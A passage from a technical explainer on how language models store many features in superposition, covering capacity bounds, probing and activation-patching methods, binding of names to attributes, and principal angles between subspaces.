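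The probability in this theorem is taken over both the random directions and the values, whereas a trained model has one fixed set of directions. The theorem still limits how often most fixed sets fail. If the overall failure probability is 1%, at least 90% of random sets of directions fail on no more than 10% of inputs. This holds only if the inputs are chosen independently of the directions, so it does not cover an adversary who knows the model and looks for features that interfere.

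### A million features with twenty active

Take m = 1,000,000, k = 20 and ε = 0.5, with random directions and no noise. For a guarantee that covers every input, the calculation is:

- permitted overlap per pair: μ = 0.5/20 = 0.025
- first factor: 2/0.025² = 3,200
- second factor: 2 ln 1,000,000 = 27.63
- dimensions: 3,200 × 27.63 ≈ 88,400

This calculation omits the ln(1/δ) term but still proves that suitable vectors exist. A 99% chance of drawing suitable vectors on the first attempt requires about 103,000 dimensions.

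For a typical input, the calculation is:

- first factor: 2 × 20/0.5² = 160
- second factor, keeping only its main term: ln 1,000,000 = 13.82
- dimensions: 160 × 13.82 ≈ 2,210

The second figure, 2,210 dimensions, is 40 times smaller, but it is only the approximate scale of the requirement, not a guarantee. The full second factor is ln(2m/δ), where δ is the failure probability. For δ = 1%, this factor is 19.11, which raises the requirement to about 3,060 dimensions. With 2,210 dimensions, the normal approximation suggests that at least one of the million readouts is off by more than 0.5 on about one input in seven.

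With those 2,210 dimensions, the worst input produces far more crosstalk than a typical one. The crosstalk on a readout has a standard deviation of about 0.095, but the 20 features, out of a million, with the largest positive overlaps with a given feature would together add about 1.8 to its readout. A random input activates exactly those 20 about once in 4 × 10¹⁰¹ cases.

Fewer than 88,400 dimensions are enough, because limiting the overlap of each pair separately is stricter than necessary. Applying Vompa's bound on the crosstalk to every combination of 20 features, with every pattern of signs, shows that about 42,000 suffice. This number still grows roughly as k², because the formula multiplies k by the logarithm of the number of combinations, which itself grows roughly as k log(m/k). The Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review, implies that a million unit vectors need at least about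 1,600 dimensions to keep every overlap below 0.025.

The number of dimensions needed depends much more on how many features are active than on how many there are in total. Doubling the total to two million raises the 88,400 dimensions by about 4,400 and the 2,210 by about 110. In the next table, m stays at a million and the error at 0.5, while k varies.

| Active features (k) | Every input, with a budget for each pair | Typical input, 1% failure probability |
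|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,530 | 760 |
| 10 | 22,100 | 1,530 |
| 20 | 88,400 | 3,060 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 15,300 |
| 300 | 1,000,000 | 45,900 |

For 100 or more active features, the budget for each pair would require over two million dimensions, so giving each feature its own dimension would take fewer. A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions could carry a million features with only 4 active at a time under this budget, or with 26 active under the typical-case guarantee. Both figures are well below Templeton and colleagues' count of somewhat under 300 active features for Claude 3 Sonnet. If that count is about right for the model itself, a stream of this width with random directions could not read a million features of equal strength without errors. If the strengths were unequal, the strongest features would be easier to read, but the weakest would be indistinguishable from the crosstalk.

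### Bits per neuron

Capacity can also be measured in bits, which accounts for readouts that are useful but unreliable. A vector with unlimited numerical precision could hold any number of messages, so this measure requires limited precision or noise. Shi and colleagues give the count for limited precision. If an entry of the vector lies between −1 and 1 and values 0.01 apart are distinguishable, the entry can hold at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits.

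Crosstalk reduces this to a small fraction when the readout is linear. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, analysed the same kind of memory network as in their 2018 paper, with M symbols from an alphabet of D stored in N neurons. The decoder computes a linear readout for every symbol in the alphabet and returns the one with the highest reading. For high accuracy, the number of neurons per stored symbol has to be approximately

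N/M ≈ 4 × (ln(D − 1) − ln(2e))

where e is the permitted error rate. The dimensions thus grow linearly with the number of stored items and logarithmically with the number of possible items, as in Vompa's guarantee.

For an alphabet of 27 symbols (the letters and a space), a more accurate version of the formula gives about 23 neurons per stored symbol for 99% accuracy. A network of 1,000 neurons can store about 44 symbols at that accuracy, or 0.2 bits per neuron. Frady and colleagues found that the total retrievable information peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per neuron. At that peak, by their formula, the network stores roughly 150 symbols, about a third of which are retrieved incorrectly. For large alphabets, the maximum is slightly above 0.5 bits per neuron.

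In the example with a million features, specifying which 20 are active takes 338 bits, or about 0.15 bits per dimension with 2,210 dimensions and 0.004 with 88,400. The extra dimensions guard against inputs that almost never occur.

Frady and colleagues also trained the encoding and decoding vectors of a 1,000-neuron network. Training raised its recall to the level the theory predicts for random vectors, but no higher. The symbols in this test were random, so they had no regularities that training could exploit. More elaborate decoders achieve higher rates. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (2023), Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues combined methods from compressed sensing with interference cancellation, a technique from communications engineering. They reached 1.40 bits per dimension for small codebooks and 1.26 for larger ones, up from previous bests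 of 1.20 and 0.60.

### How many features trained toy models represent

The bounds describe the best possible choice of vectors, or random ones, but training may leave some features out. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied this in the small ReLU network from *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained it to reconstruct 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active, and varied the width of the layer that stores them.

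In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although all had the same statistics. The representation vectors in one group had lengths of order 1, while those in the other shrank almost to zero. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width all 10,000 had substantial vectors. The error fell slowly with width up to that point, then approximately in proportion to 1/d. Superposition occurred on both sides of the transition, because the networks always represented more features than they had dimensions.

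The transition occurs where leaving a feature out and representing it produce similar errors. Leaving a feature out produces an average squared error proportional to k/m, whatever the width. Representing it produces an error proportional to (k²/(md)) × log(m/k), mostly from crosstalk. The two are similar when d is of the order of k log(m/k), and the trained networks followed this rule as Guo and colleagues varied the number of active features. Because the network's readout is a linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU, the k² law would apply if the network had to decode every input correctly. But training minimises the average error, which very rare combinations of features barely affect.

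When some features were active more often than others, the frequent ones received vectors first. Representing every feature then required a greater width, but the error was lower at any given width. A model may therefore achieve a low average error while omitting rare features entirely. No decoder can recover the omitted features, because the activation contains no information about them.

### What the bounds leave out

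The guarantees for random directions apply equally to every combination of features, but training can adapt the directions to the combinations that occur. It may even give similar directions to features that often occur together. In Vompa's example, the directions for "Christmas" and "December" overlap, which strengthens both readings and usually helps. The overlap causes a problem in "Christmas in July", because "Christmas" raises the reading for "December". Learned directions can therefore perform better than the typical-case estimate on familiar combinations and worse on unusual ones.

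The bounds also set the same error limit for every feature. A model that relies mainly on a few features can represent those accurately and others poorly or not at all. Shi and colleagues describe a measure of how a model divides its dimensions among features. Each feature's score is the fraction of a dimension it receives, calculated as the squared inner product of its representation vector with itself, divided by the sum of that vector's squared inner products with all representation vectors, including itself. A feature orthogonal to all others scores 1, and each of three features at 120° scores 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The scores add up to at most d. In a toy model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022, the most important features each received a whole dimension and the least important received nothing. Features of intermediate importance shared dimensions if their values had heavy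 enough tails, as the values of rarely active features do.

Transformers also contain nonlinear layers, and several in succession can do more than a single readout with a threshold. They could estimate the strongest features, subtract their contributions and then read the weaker ones. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoding of this general kind, but it is not known whether language models do so.

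There is some evidence that iterative decoding suits language models' activations. Vompa trained sparse autoencoders with 32 active features on layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions. A standard autoencoder, which reads all features in one step, raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100. An autoencoder that repeatedly picks the strongest remaining feature and subtracts it raised the loss by only 0.041. Another iterative method, which adjusts all the features together, raised it by 0.098 after 4 rounds and 0.132 after 16, so iteration alone does not explain the improvement. Vompa attributes the improvement to removing the largest contributions first, which helps because feature values in language models are steeply unequal.

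Storing a feature in readable form is easier than computing with it. The number of features that linear readouts can separate grows exponentially with d, but a layer with 16,384 neurons computes only 16,384 readouts, so most of those features would go unread in any one layer. Computing new features from superposed ones is harder still. Adler and Shavit showed in 2024 that a network of width d and fixed depth can compute only on the order of d²/log d output features for certain families of logical functions, because its weights can specify only a limited number of different computations. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), they also found constructions that come close to d² by applying a threshold after every stage. A construction by Hänni and colleagues, which mostly keeps approximate linear values and corrects their errors between stages, handles circuits of width about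 d^1.5. For 4,096 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, d^1.5 is about 260,000 features and d² is about 17 million.

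## Finding where a model stores each item

Researchers don't know a trained model's representation and probe vectors in advance, so they have to estimate them. They run the model on many prompts that differ in the items of interest, record the residual stream at a chosen token and layer, and look for directions along which the activations vary with each item. They then change the activations along those directions to see whether the model's answers change.

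### Varying the items independently

The features "cat" and "happy" from the earlier example have the representation vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The simplest estimate of the "cat" direction is the mean activation of cat texts minus the mean activation of other texts. If happy texts are equally common in both groups, the "happy" vector cancels and the difference is the correct vector, (1, 0). But if 80% of the cat texts are happy and only 20% of the others are, the difference also includes 0.6 times the "happy" vector, and the estimate becomes (1.36, 0.48). The cosine between this estimate and the "happy" vector is 0.83, while the true value is 0.6. This method therefore makes correlated items appear to overlap more than they do.

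Assigning the items at random avoids this problem if there are enough prompts. The items remain slightly dependent if no value may occur twice in a prompt, because giving one character a trait rules it out for the others. Other properties of the prompt can also vary with the item. In a list, for instance, later items have higher token positions. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for a direction that encodes an item's order. To separate order from position, they also built prompts in which filler words changed the token positions but not the order.

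### Choosing the token and the layer

A model may store an item on several tokens, and often not on the most obvious one. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) found that the token after a name also carried information about which attribute belonged to that name. A probe that fails on one token therefore doesn't show that the item is missing from the others.

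The choice of layer matters just as much. In Llama 2 7B, Dai and colleagues found a clear direction for order in middle layers such as layer 8, while the points for different positions were mixed together in early and late layers. Researchers often try every layer and keep the one with the best result. This inflates the reported accuracy unless they choose the layer using one set of prompts and measure accuracy on another.

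A difference of one layer can also change an experiment's result. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) copied the last token's activation from one prompt to another in Gemma 2 2B. At one layer, this transferred a pointer to the answer, which worked only if the answer also appeared in the second prompt. Copying the activation one layer later transferred the answer itself.

### Class means and trained probes

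One can average the activations for each value of an item and subtract the overall mean, as Gong did for letters. Fifteen traits produce 15 such vectors, which span at most 14 dimensions because they sum to zero when each trait is equally common. If the items vary independently, these vectors estimate how the model writes the item. The weights of a trained classifier are instead probe vectors, which show how one can read the item from the activations.

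The two methods can give very different angles. The exact probes for "cat" and "happy" are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Their cosine is −0.6, while the cosine between the representation vectors is +0.6. Comparing two trained probes therefore doesn't show how much the stored items overlap. Neither method shows which direction the model's later layers read.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, without using labels. Dai and colleagues used it to find the direction for order. The largest variation can come from something else, however, such as the topic of the text. Partial least squares finds directions that vary together with given labels. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) applied it to middle layers of Llama 3 8B and needed only two to five directions to predict which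 entity and which relation an attribute belonged to. Because a method that uses labels can find spurious patterns when activations have thousands of dimensions, they also fitted it to randomly assigned labels as a control.

### Holding out whole prompts

A single prompt can supply dozens of activations. If a researcher divides them at random into training and test data, one sentence of a description may end up in the training data and the next in the test data. The probe can then score well by relying on features specific to that passage. Holding out whole prompts for testing prevents this.

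Testing a probe on held-out prompts doesn't prevent every kind of leakage. When many prompts draw their descriptions from a common pool, the same description can appear in both training and test prompts. A stricter test holds out entire descriptions, or combinations of items, since a probe that is perfectly accurate on familiar pairs may fail on a new one.

### Checking whether the model uses the direction

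A successful probe shows only that the information is present. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it. The researcher runs the model on two prompts with different answers, copies some activations from the first run (the source) into the second (the target), and checks whether the model now gives the source prompt's answer.

Copying a whole activation transfers everything it contains, so a changed answer may come from something other than the item. A change at one token can also spread to later tokens. Feng and Steinhardt avoided this by holding the activations of the other names and attributes fixed, so they could test what each token stored.

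Copying only a small subspace is more specific but can cause a *subspace illusion*, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. The chosen direction may combine one component that varies with the item but doesn't affect the answer and another that affects the answer but normally stays constant. Patching along this direction changes the answer, even though the model doesn't normally use the direction to carry the item.

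Any large change can damage the model's performance, so a standard control is to make an equally large change in a random direction. When Dai and colleagues ran this control in 2026, a change within the subspace they had found sharply reduced accuracy, while the random change had little or no effect.

### Two characters on one token

Bogdan and Lindsey used these methods to find out how one token can carry the traits of two characters. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters. Every character has one of 15 traits, such as "athletic", "honest" or "calm", which four sentences imply. One character, for example, watches raindrops run slowly down a window and collects smooth stones from riverbeds. Bogdan and Lindsey recorded the activation at the full stop of each sentence in layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, which gave 32 activations per prompt. They chose full stops because preliminary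 tests detected traits more reliably there than on random tokens. They trained the probes on 80% of the prompts.

An ordinary probe has a single set of directions for the 15 traits. But the model might write "tall" in one direction on Alice's own tokens and in another on the tokens of Bob, who comes next. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore designed a *multi-slot probe*, in which several linear classifiers, the slots, learn different sets of directions. Each character also has a routing layer that determines how much weight each slot receives. For an activation h, a character e and four slots, the probe calculates

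αₑ = softmax(Rₑᵀh)

zₖ = Wₖᵀh, for each slot k from 1 to 4

pₑ = softmax(αₑ₁z₁ + αₑ₂z₂ + αₑ₃z₃ + αₑ₄z₄)

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Each character e has its own matrix Rₑ, which produces the four routing weights in αₑ. The matrix Wₖ contains one probe vector per trait, so zₖ is slot k's list of 15 trait scores. The result pₑ is the estimated probability of each trait for character e. All characters share the same four slots. Training adjusts the slots and the routing layers together, without specifying what each slot should represent.

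At every full stop, the probe must predict the traits of all characters described so far, for a total of 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions per prompt. The first slot came to specialise in the character whose description contained the full stop, and the second in the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call them the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. Traits of characters further back were harder to recover, except for the first character's trait, which remained readable far into the text.

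| Model | 1 slot | 2 slots | 3 slots | 4 slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.7% | 47.0% | 54.2% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28.7% | 44.1% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7% | 46.6% | 51.0% | 51.0% |

These overall accuracies look low because most of the 144 predictions concern earlier characters. A probe that always read the current character correctly and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that also read the preceding character correctly would score about 46%. The gain from the second slot is therefore about as large as expected if that slot recovered the preceding character's trait.

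Each slot is a linear readout, but the complete probe is not, because its routing weights depend on the activation. As a check, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a separate linear probe for every combination of token and character. These probes showed the same pattern, with an overall accuracy of 50.3%.

The two main slots have very different weights, with a correlation of only 0.11. Bogdan and Lindsey conclude that the slots are largely orthogonal. This is direct evidence about the directions from which the probe reads, but only indirect evidence about those in which the model writes. (The principal angles between two subspaces provide a fuller comparison than a single correlation.)

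The traits are also arranged differently in each slot. Bogdan and Lindsey measured the similarity between the weights of every pair of traits within each slot, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation was 0.34, whereas it would be 1 if one slot were a rotated copy of the other, because rotation preserves these similarities. Random error in the trained weights would also lower the correlation, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two probes for the same slot would agree.

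The current-entity and prior-entity slots also appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. A further slot represented characters whom the current speaker had described earlier, whether that speaker was the user or the assistant. Additional slots like this one varied between model families, while the current-entity and prior-entity slots appeared in every setting.

### What the model uses the two slots for

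Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether Qwen3-32B uses the prior-entity slot. They switched to short lists of six characters with one trait each and ran 200 trials for each question. In a typical list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, and David is brave, in that order.

The first question was who came after Alice. In the source prompt, Alice and Carol swapped places, so David followed Alice. Bogdan and Lindsey copied the activations on Bob's and David's sentences from this prompt into the original one. Those sentences have the same words in both prompts, but David's tokens now carried the information that Alice had come before him. The model's preference shifted from Bob towards David. The effect was larger when they copied only the *keys*, which help determine where attention heads attend, than when they copied only the *values*, which contain the information the heads retrieve.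 This suggests that the model finds Bob by attending to the token marked "the previous character is Alice".

The second question was whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits. Bogdan and Lindsey used steering because patching would not have worked: the activations from a prompt with a conflict might already contain the conclusion that there is one. They averaged the activations at trait words for each possible trait of the *preceding* character. On the word "cool" in Bob's sentence, they subtracted the average for "the previous character is tall" and added the one for "the previous character is uncool", both scaled down to a tenth. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. Steering worked on the input of the MLP layers but not on the keys and values, so the MLP layers probably compare the two slots on Bob's token.

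The prior-entity slot had no such effect on questions about a single character. When nobody in the original list was tall, copying in Bob's activations from a prompt in which Alice was tall hardly changed the model's answer to whether anyone in the list was tall. Only Bob's tokens encoded the trait after this change, so the result is strong evidence that the model does not use the slot for this question. Copying Alice's activations instead made the model answer "yes".

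The model also did not use the slot when it named the tall character. Bogdan and Lindsey swapped Alice's and Carol's traits, so that Carol was tall in the source prompt. Copying the activations on Alice's and Carol's own tokens changed the answer, but copying the activations on the tokens of the characters after them did not.

The model thus uses the prior-entity slot for questions about order and conflict but not for questions about a trait or a name, even though a probe can read the answers to those questions from the slot. Whether a model uses a direction therefore depends on the task. This means crosstalk in the prior-entity slot could disturb an answer about who came after Alice without affecting an answer about who is tall.

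### Two subjects and one object

Models can usually avoid relying on the prior-entity slot because each character has tokens of their own. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for sentences that make this harder, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here "food" belongs to both a statement about Alice and one about Bob. The model then had to complete a sentence such as "Alice is the one who prepares" with either "food" or "drinks". They used 100 variations of the text with four questions each, or 400 prompts.

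Random guessing would give 50%. A model could reach 75% by storing only one of the two statements at each object, because it would answer two of the four questions correctly and guess one of the other two right on average. Scores up to 75% therefore don't prove that a model can store both.

Two control conditions used the same facts. In one, every statement had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), and most models were almost perfect. In the other, the object came first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model could store each statement at a different name. Models did much better on these sentences than on the originals.

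On the original sentences, Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama 3.3 70B, also regularly made errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Bogdan and Lindsey discarded answers that were neither of the two objects, but every model they included gave a valid answer at least 79% of the time.

They attribute the failures to the difficulty of storing two relationships on one token and retrieving them. The controls support this explanation, but the models could also fail because the original word order is rarer in ordinary text than either alternative. It is also unclear how the successful models solve the task. They might combine each name and verb into a single vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots, or store one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop after it. The test required an immediate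 answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing first can split the sentence in two and avoid the problem.

### How a model connects a name with its attribute

Storing "Alice" and "tall" is not enough to answer who is tall, because the model must also know that they belong together. Researchers call this *binding*. Feng and Steinhardt propose that models mark both members of a pair with a shared label, the *binding ID*, which they add as a vector:

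activation on a name = vector for the name + binding vector for names in pair k

activation on an attribute = vector for the attribute + binding vector for attributes in pair k

To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the attribute whose binding vector corresponds to hers.

Their main test used texts that place two people in two capitals, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They estimated the difference between the activations in the first and second pairs, averaging over 500 samples to cancel out the particular names and countries. They then used this difference to swap the binding vectors of the two countries in LLaMA 30B. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now connected Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping the binding vectors of the names as well restored the original pairs and raised accuracy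 to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

These binding vectors can interfere with each other. In LLaMA 13B, accuracy was high when the vectors of two pairs were far apart, but it fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when Feng and Steinhardt moved them closer together. A model can therefore give the wrong country even if the names and countries themselves are perfectly readable, because the vectors that connect them are too close to tell apart.

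Binding vectors from one task work fairly well in other tasks. Feng and Steinhardt took a task with three people and three countries and replaced its binding vectors with those from other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with vectors from a task about fruit and 71% with vectors from a task about coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the task's own vectors and 33% by chance. However, they also found a question-answering task that the model solved in a different way.

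Dai and colleagues found in 2024 that much of this label is the pair's place in the list. They gave Llama 2 7B texts listing the contents of seven boxes. One text began with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. When they moved the activation of "Z" in the question one step along the direction that encodes order, the model answered "stone" instead of "coffee". A second step produced "map". The steps were not perfectly regular, and the model sometimes skipped an object or gave the same one twice. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) accordingly treats the ordering subspace as a more precise version of the binding-ID account.

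In 2026, Dai and colleagues extended the idea to texts that state several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. The activations formed a grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. When they moved the activation of "Berlin" across this grid, the model favoured "Berlin" most in the cell for the correct person and relation, and smoothly less with distance from the cell's centre. Confusion therefore seems most likely between neighbouring cells, which can hold facts about different people or about the same person.

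### What happens in longer lists

A model that labels items by their order needs a distinct label for each position in the list. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found a subspace in GPT-2 small that has too little room to keep the positions in a long list distinct. They worked from the model's weights rather than its activations, using singular value decomposition to split the matrices of each attention head into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes another. Some heads send a later head a signal about which words to avoid copying, and most of this signal passed through only one or two of the 64 parts. Merullo and colleagues call such narrow connections *communication channels*.

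To check for a subspace illusion, they patched these channels in sentences where GPT-2 had to choose between two names. The patch removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the original name but switched the answer in only 35% of cases. A single direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimised for this purpose removed 111.5% of the preference, reversing it on average, and switched the answer in 45% of cases. The channels therefore carry much of the relevant signal.

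Merullo and colleagues then gave the model a shopping list, repeated all but one of the objects in a different order, and had the model supply the missing one. They set the outputs of three channels to many different values and recorded which object the later head attended to. Each place in the list had its own region in this three-dimensional space. The regions shrank as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects. Moving the activations into the region for the correct object raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects and to about 51% for eight, which was roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four objects.

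This is close to a direct demonstration of interference from crowding. But the intervention used knowledge of the correct answer, so it shows that the model used the available space poorly without showing that the model could easily do better by itself. The evidence also comes from very small models, and the method for finding channels between heads doesn't apply directly to the rotary position encoding that most newer models use.

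Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that larger models use other signals besides order. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and lists of up to 20 groups. For a list such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", they distinguish three mechanisms for finding what Ann loves. A model can retrieve the item from the first group (*positional*), retrieve it from the group that contains "Ann" (*lexical*), or follow a pointer directly to "ale" (*reflexive*).

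All three normally lead to the same answer, so ordinary prompts can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore paired the list above with a second one: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea". They ran the second prompt with a question about what Ann loves, then copied the final token's activation into the first prompt, whose question was about Tim. A signal for "second group" would produce "jam", a signal for "Ann" would produce "ale", and a pointer to "pie" would produce "pie".

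In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal controlled the answer for groups at the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers for groups in the middle. There the positional signal spread over neighbouring groups, and the other two signals mattered more. Earlier studies could not have detected this because they used lists of two or three pairs, which hardly have a middle.

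Gur-Arieh and colleagues also predicted the probabilities that Gemma assigned to each possible answer. A formula that combined all three mechanisms scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. One that placed all the probability on the positional answer scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. Allowing the positional signal to spread, without adding the other mechanisms, raised the score to between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the improvement therefore comes from accounting for the model's confusion between neighbouring positions.

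### Why linear probes can separate the slots

Smolensky's tensor products, which are sums of filler-role pairs, can describe slots and binding together. On Alice's own tokens, the filler might be "tall" and the role "current entity". Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, argue that linear probes work because they pick out the filler of one role. A reading vector recovers that filler exactly if its inner product is 1 with the role's vector and 0 with the other roles' vectors, just as the corrected probe for "cat" is unaffected by "happy".

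Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They fitted a formula, a sum of filler–role products followed by a linear map, to the activations at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo 2 13B and GPT-OSS-20B. The formula explained more than 60% of the variation in each model's activations. They calculated probes for the subject, verb and object directly from the formula, and these largely matched the accuracy of trained probes. They also replaced one of the two runs used in patching with a difference calculated from the formula, and the effects were almost identical to those of ordinary patching.

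The sentences all had the same structure, and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles themselves, so the results don't show that a model organises free text in this way. The formula can also fit quite different slots, because its linear map can stretch the traits differently for each role, which would change the similarities between the traits. So the correlation of 0.34 that Bogdan and Lindsey found is evidence against the prior-entity slot being a rotated copy of the current-entity slot, but not against both slots using the same underlying fillers.

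## Measuring the overlap of two subspaces

One cosine describes the overlap of two items that each occupy a single direction. Most items occupy more than one. For example, 20 letters span up to 19 dimensions, and 15 traits span up to 14. Two subspaces of this size contain many pairs of directions, some close together and others at right angles. *Principal angles* describe the whole arrangement with a short list of numbers.

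### Principal angles

The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions orthogonal to the pair already found, and so on until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two q-dimensional subspaces therefore have q principal angles, each between 0° and 90°. For example, two planes that cross in ordinary space share a line, so their first principal angle is 0° and their second is the usual angle between the planes.

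Each direction found in this way is orthogonal to every direction found in the other subspace except its own partner. *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) takes this property as the definition. The overlap of two 19-dimensional subspaces therefore splits into 19 separate overlaps between single directions.

### From activations to angles

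The calculation has four steps:

1. For each item, average the activations for each of its values and subtract the overall mean. This is *centring*.
2. Find an orthonormal basis for each item's subspace, meaning vectors of length 1 that are at right angles to one another and span it. Write the two bases as the columns of matrices Q₁ and Q₂.
3. Multiply the transpose of the first by the second: M = Q₁ᵀQ₂. The entries of M are the inner products between the two sets of basis vectors.
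4. Take the singular values of M. They are the cosines of the principal angles, from the smallest angle to the largest.

The last step works because every vector of length 1 in the first subspace can be written as Q₁x, and every vector of length 1 in the second as Q₂y, where x and y also have length 1. Their inner product is xᵀMy, and its largest possible value is the largest singular value of M. Repeating the argument with vectors orthogonal to those already chosen gives the other angles. *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) gives the full derivation.

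The second step usually uses QR factorisation, which *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) also recommends. But when the traits are equally common, the 15 centred averages span only 14 dimensions, so a QR factorisation of all 15 returns an extra direction determined only by rounding errors. Leaving out one average avoids this, as does using a singular value decomposition and discarding directions with singular values near zero.

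A case in four dimensions is small enough to do by hand. Suppose the first item varies only in the first two coordinates, so that (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) form its basis. The second item's centred averages span the plane through (4, 3, 3, 4) and (4, −3, 3, −4). These vectors are already orthogonal, since 16 − 9 + 9 − 16 = 0. Dividing each by its length, √50, gives (0.566, 0.424, 0.424, 0.566) and (0.566, −0.424, 0.424, −0.566). Inner products with the first basis simply pick out the first two coordinates, so M has the rows

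(0.566, 0.566) and (0.424, −0.424)

The squares of the singular values of M are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ. The diagonal entries of MMᵀ are 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 and 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36, and both off-diagonal entries are 0.24 − 0.24 = 0. The singular values are therefore 0.8 and 0.6, and the principal angles are about 37° and 53°.

No two basis vectors in this example have a cosine above 0.57, but the subspaces contain the directions (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), which have a cosine of 0.8. Comparing individual trait vectors one pair at a time can likewise miss the closest directions in the subspaces they span.

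Cosines measure very small angles poorly because the cosine hardly changes near 0°. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that double-precision arithmetic could not resolve angles below 10⁻⁸, and recommends the hybrid algorithm in the SciPy library. This loss of precision matters only when checking whether two subspaces coincide exactly.

### Which summary to report

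Papers usually reduce the list of angles to one number, and the choice depends on the purpose.

| Summary | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest principal angle | How close a direction in one subspace can come to one in the other | 37° |
| Mean squared cosine | The average share of a direction's squared length that falls in the other subspace | 0.5 |
| Correlation of probe weights | Whether two probes use similar directions for the same value | Depends on which direction stands for which value |

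The smallest angle describes the worst case, and *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) uses it for the worst interference between two groups of features. The mean squared cosine describes a typical direction, and can be computed without singular values by dividing the sum of the squared entries of M by q. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt et al., 2026) uses it to compare behaviours such as different kinds of refusal. For subspaces of unequal size, that paper divides by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 means that the larger subspace contains the smaller one. Others average the cosines without squaring them, which gives 0.7 in the example, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

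Neither summary accounts for how much the activations vary along each direction. If the first item's variance along (1, 0, 0, 0) is ten times that along (0, 1, 0, 0), the share of its variance that falls in the second subspace is (10 × 0.64 + 0.36)/11, or 0.61 instead of 0.5. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a weighted measure of this kind in *Everyone Was Right*. They project the vectors themselves onto the other subspace and record the fraction of the squared length that remains.

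The correlation of probe weights can be zero even when two subspaces are identical. Suppose one slot uses (1, 0) for "tall" and (0, 1) for "brave", while another uses (0, 1) for "tall" and (−1, 0) for "brave". The correlation between the two sets of weights is 0, but both slots span the same plane, so both principal angles are 0°. So the correlation of 0.11 that Bogdan and Lindsey found between their two main slots shows that the probes use largely different directions for the same trait, but not how much the subspaces overlap.

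The full list of principal angles completely describes how two subspaces lie relative to each other, but any single number can miss something, as *Grassmann angles between real or complex subspaces* (2019) points out. For example, in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained small networks on addition modulo 97 and compared the 60 strongest weight directions of networks that started from different random weights. The mean cosine, 0.466, was no higher than for random subspaces. Yet on average 5.8 of the 60 directions had a counterpart in the other network with a cosine above 0.9, compared with 1.4 expected by chance.

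### The overlap expected by chance

Unrelated subspaces are never perfectly orthogonal, so an angle means little without the value that random subspaces would give. For the mean squared cosine this value is easy to derive. The matrix M has q² entries, each the inner product of two unit vectors, and the square of such an inner product averages 1/d for random directions in d dimensions. The squared entries add up to q²/d on average, and dividing by q gives

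expected mean squared cosine = q/d

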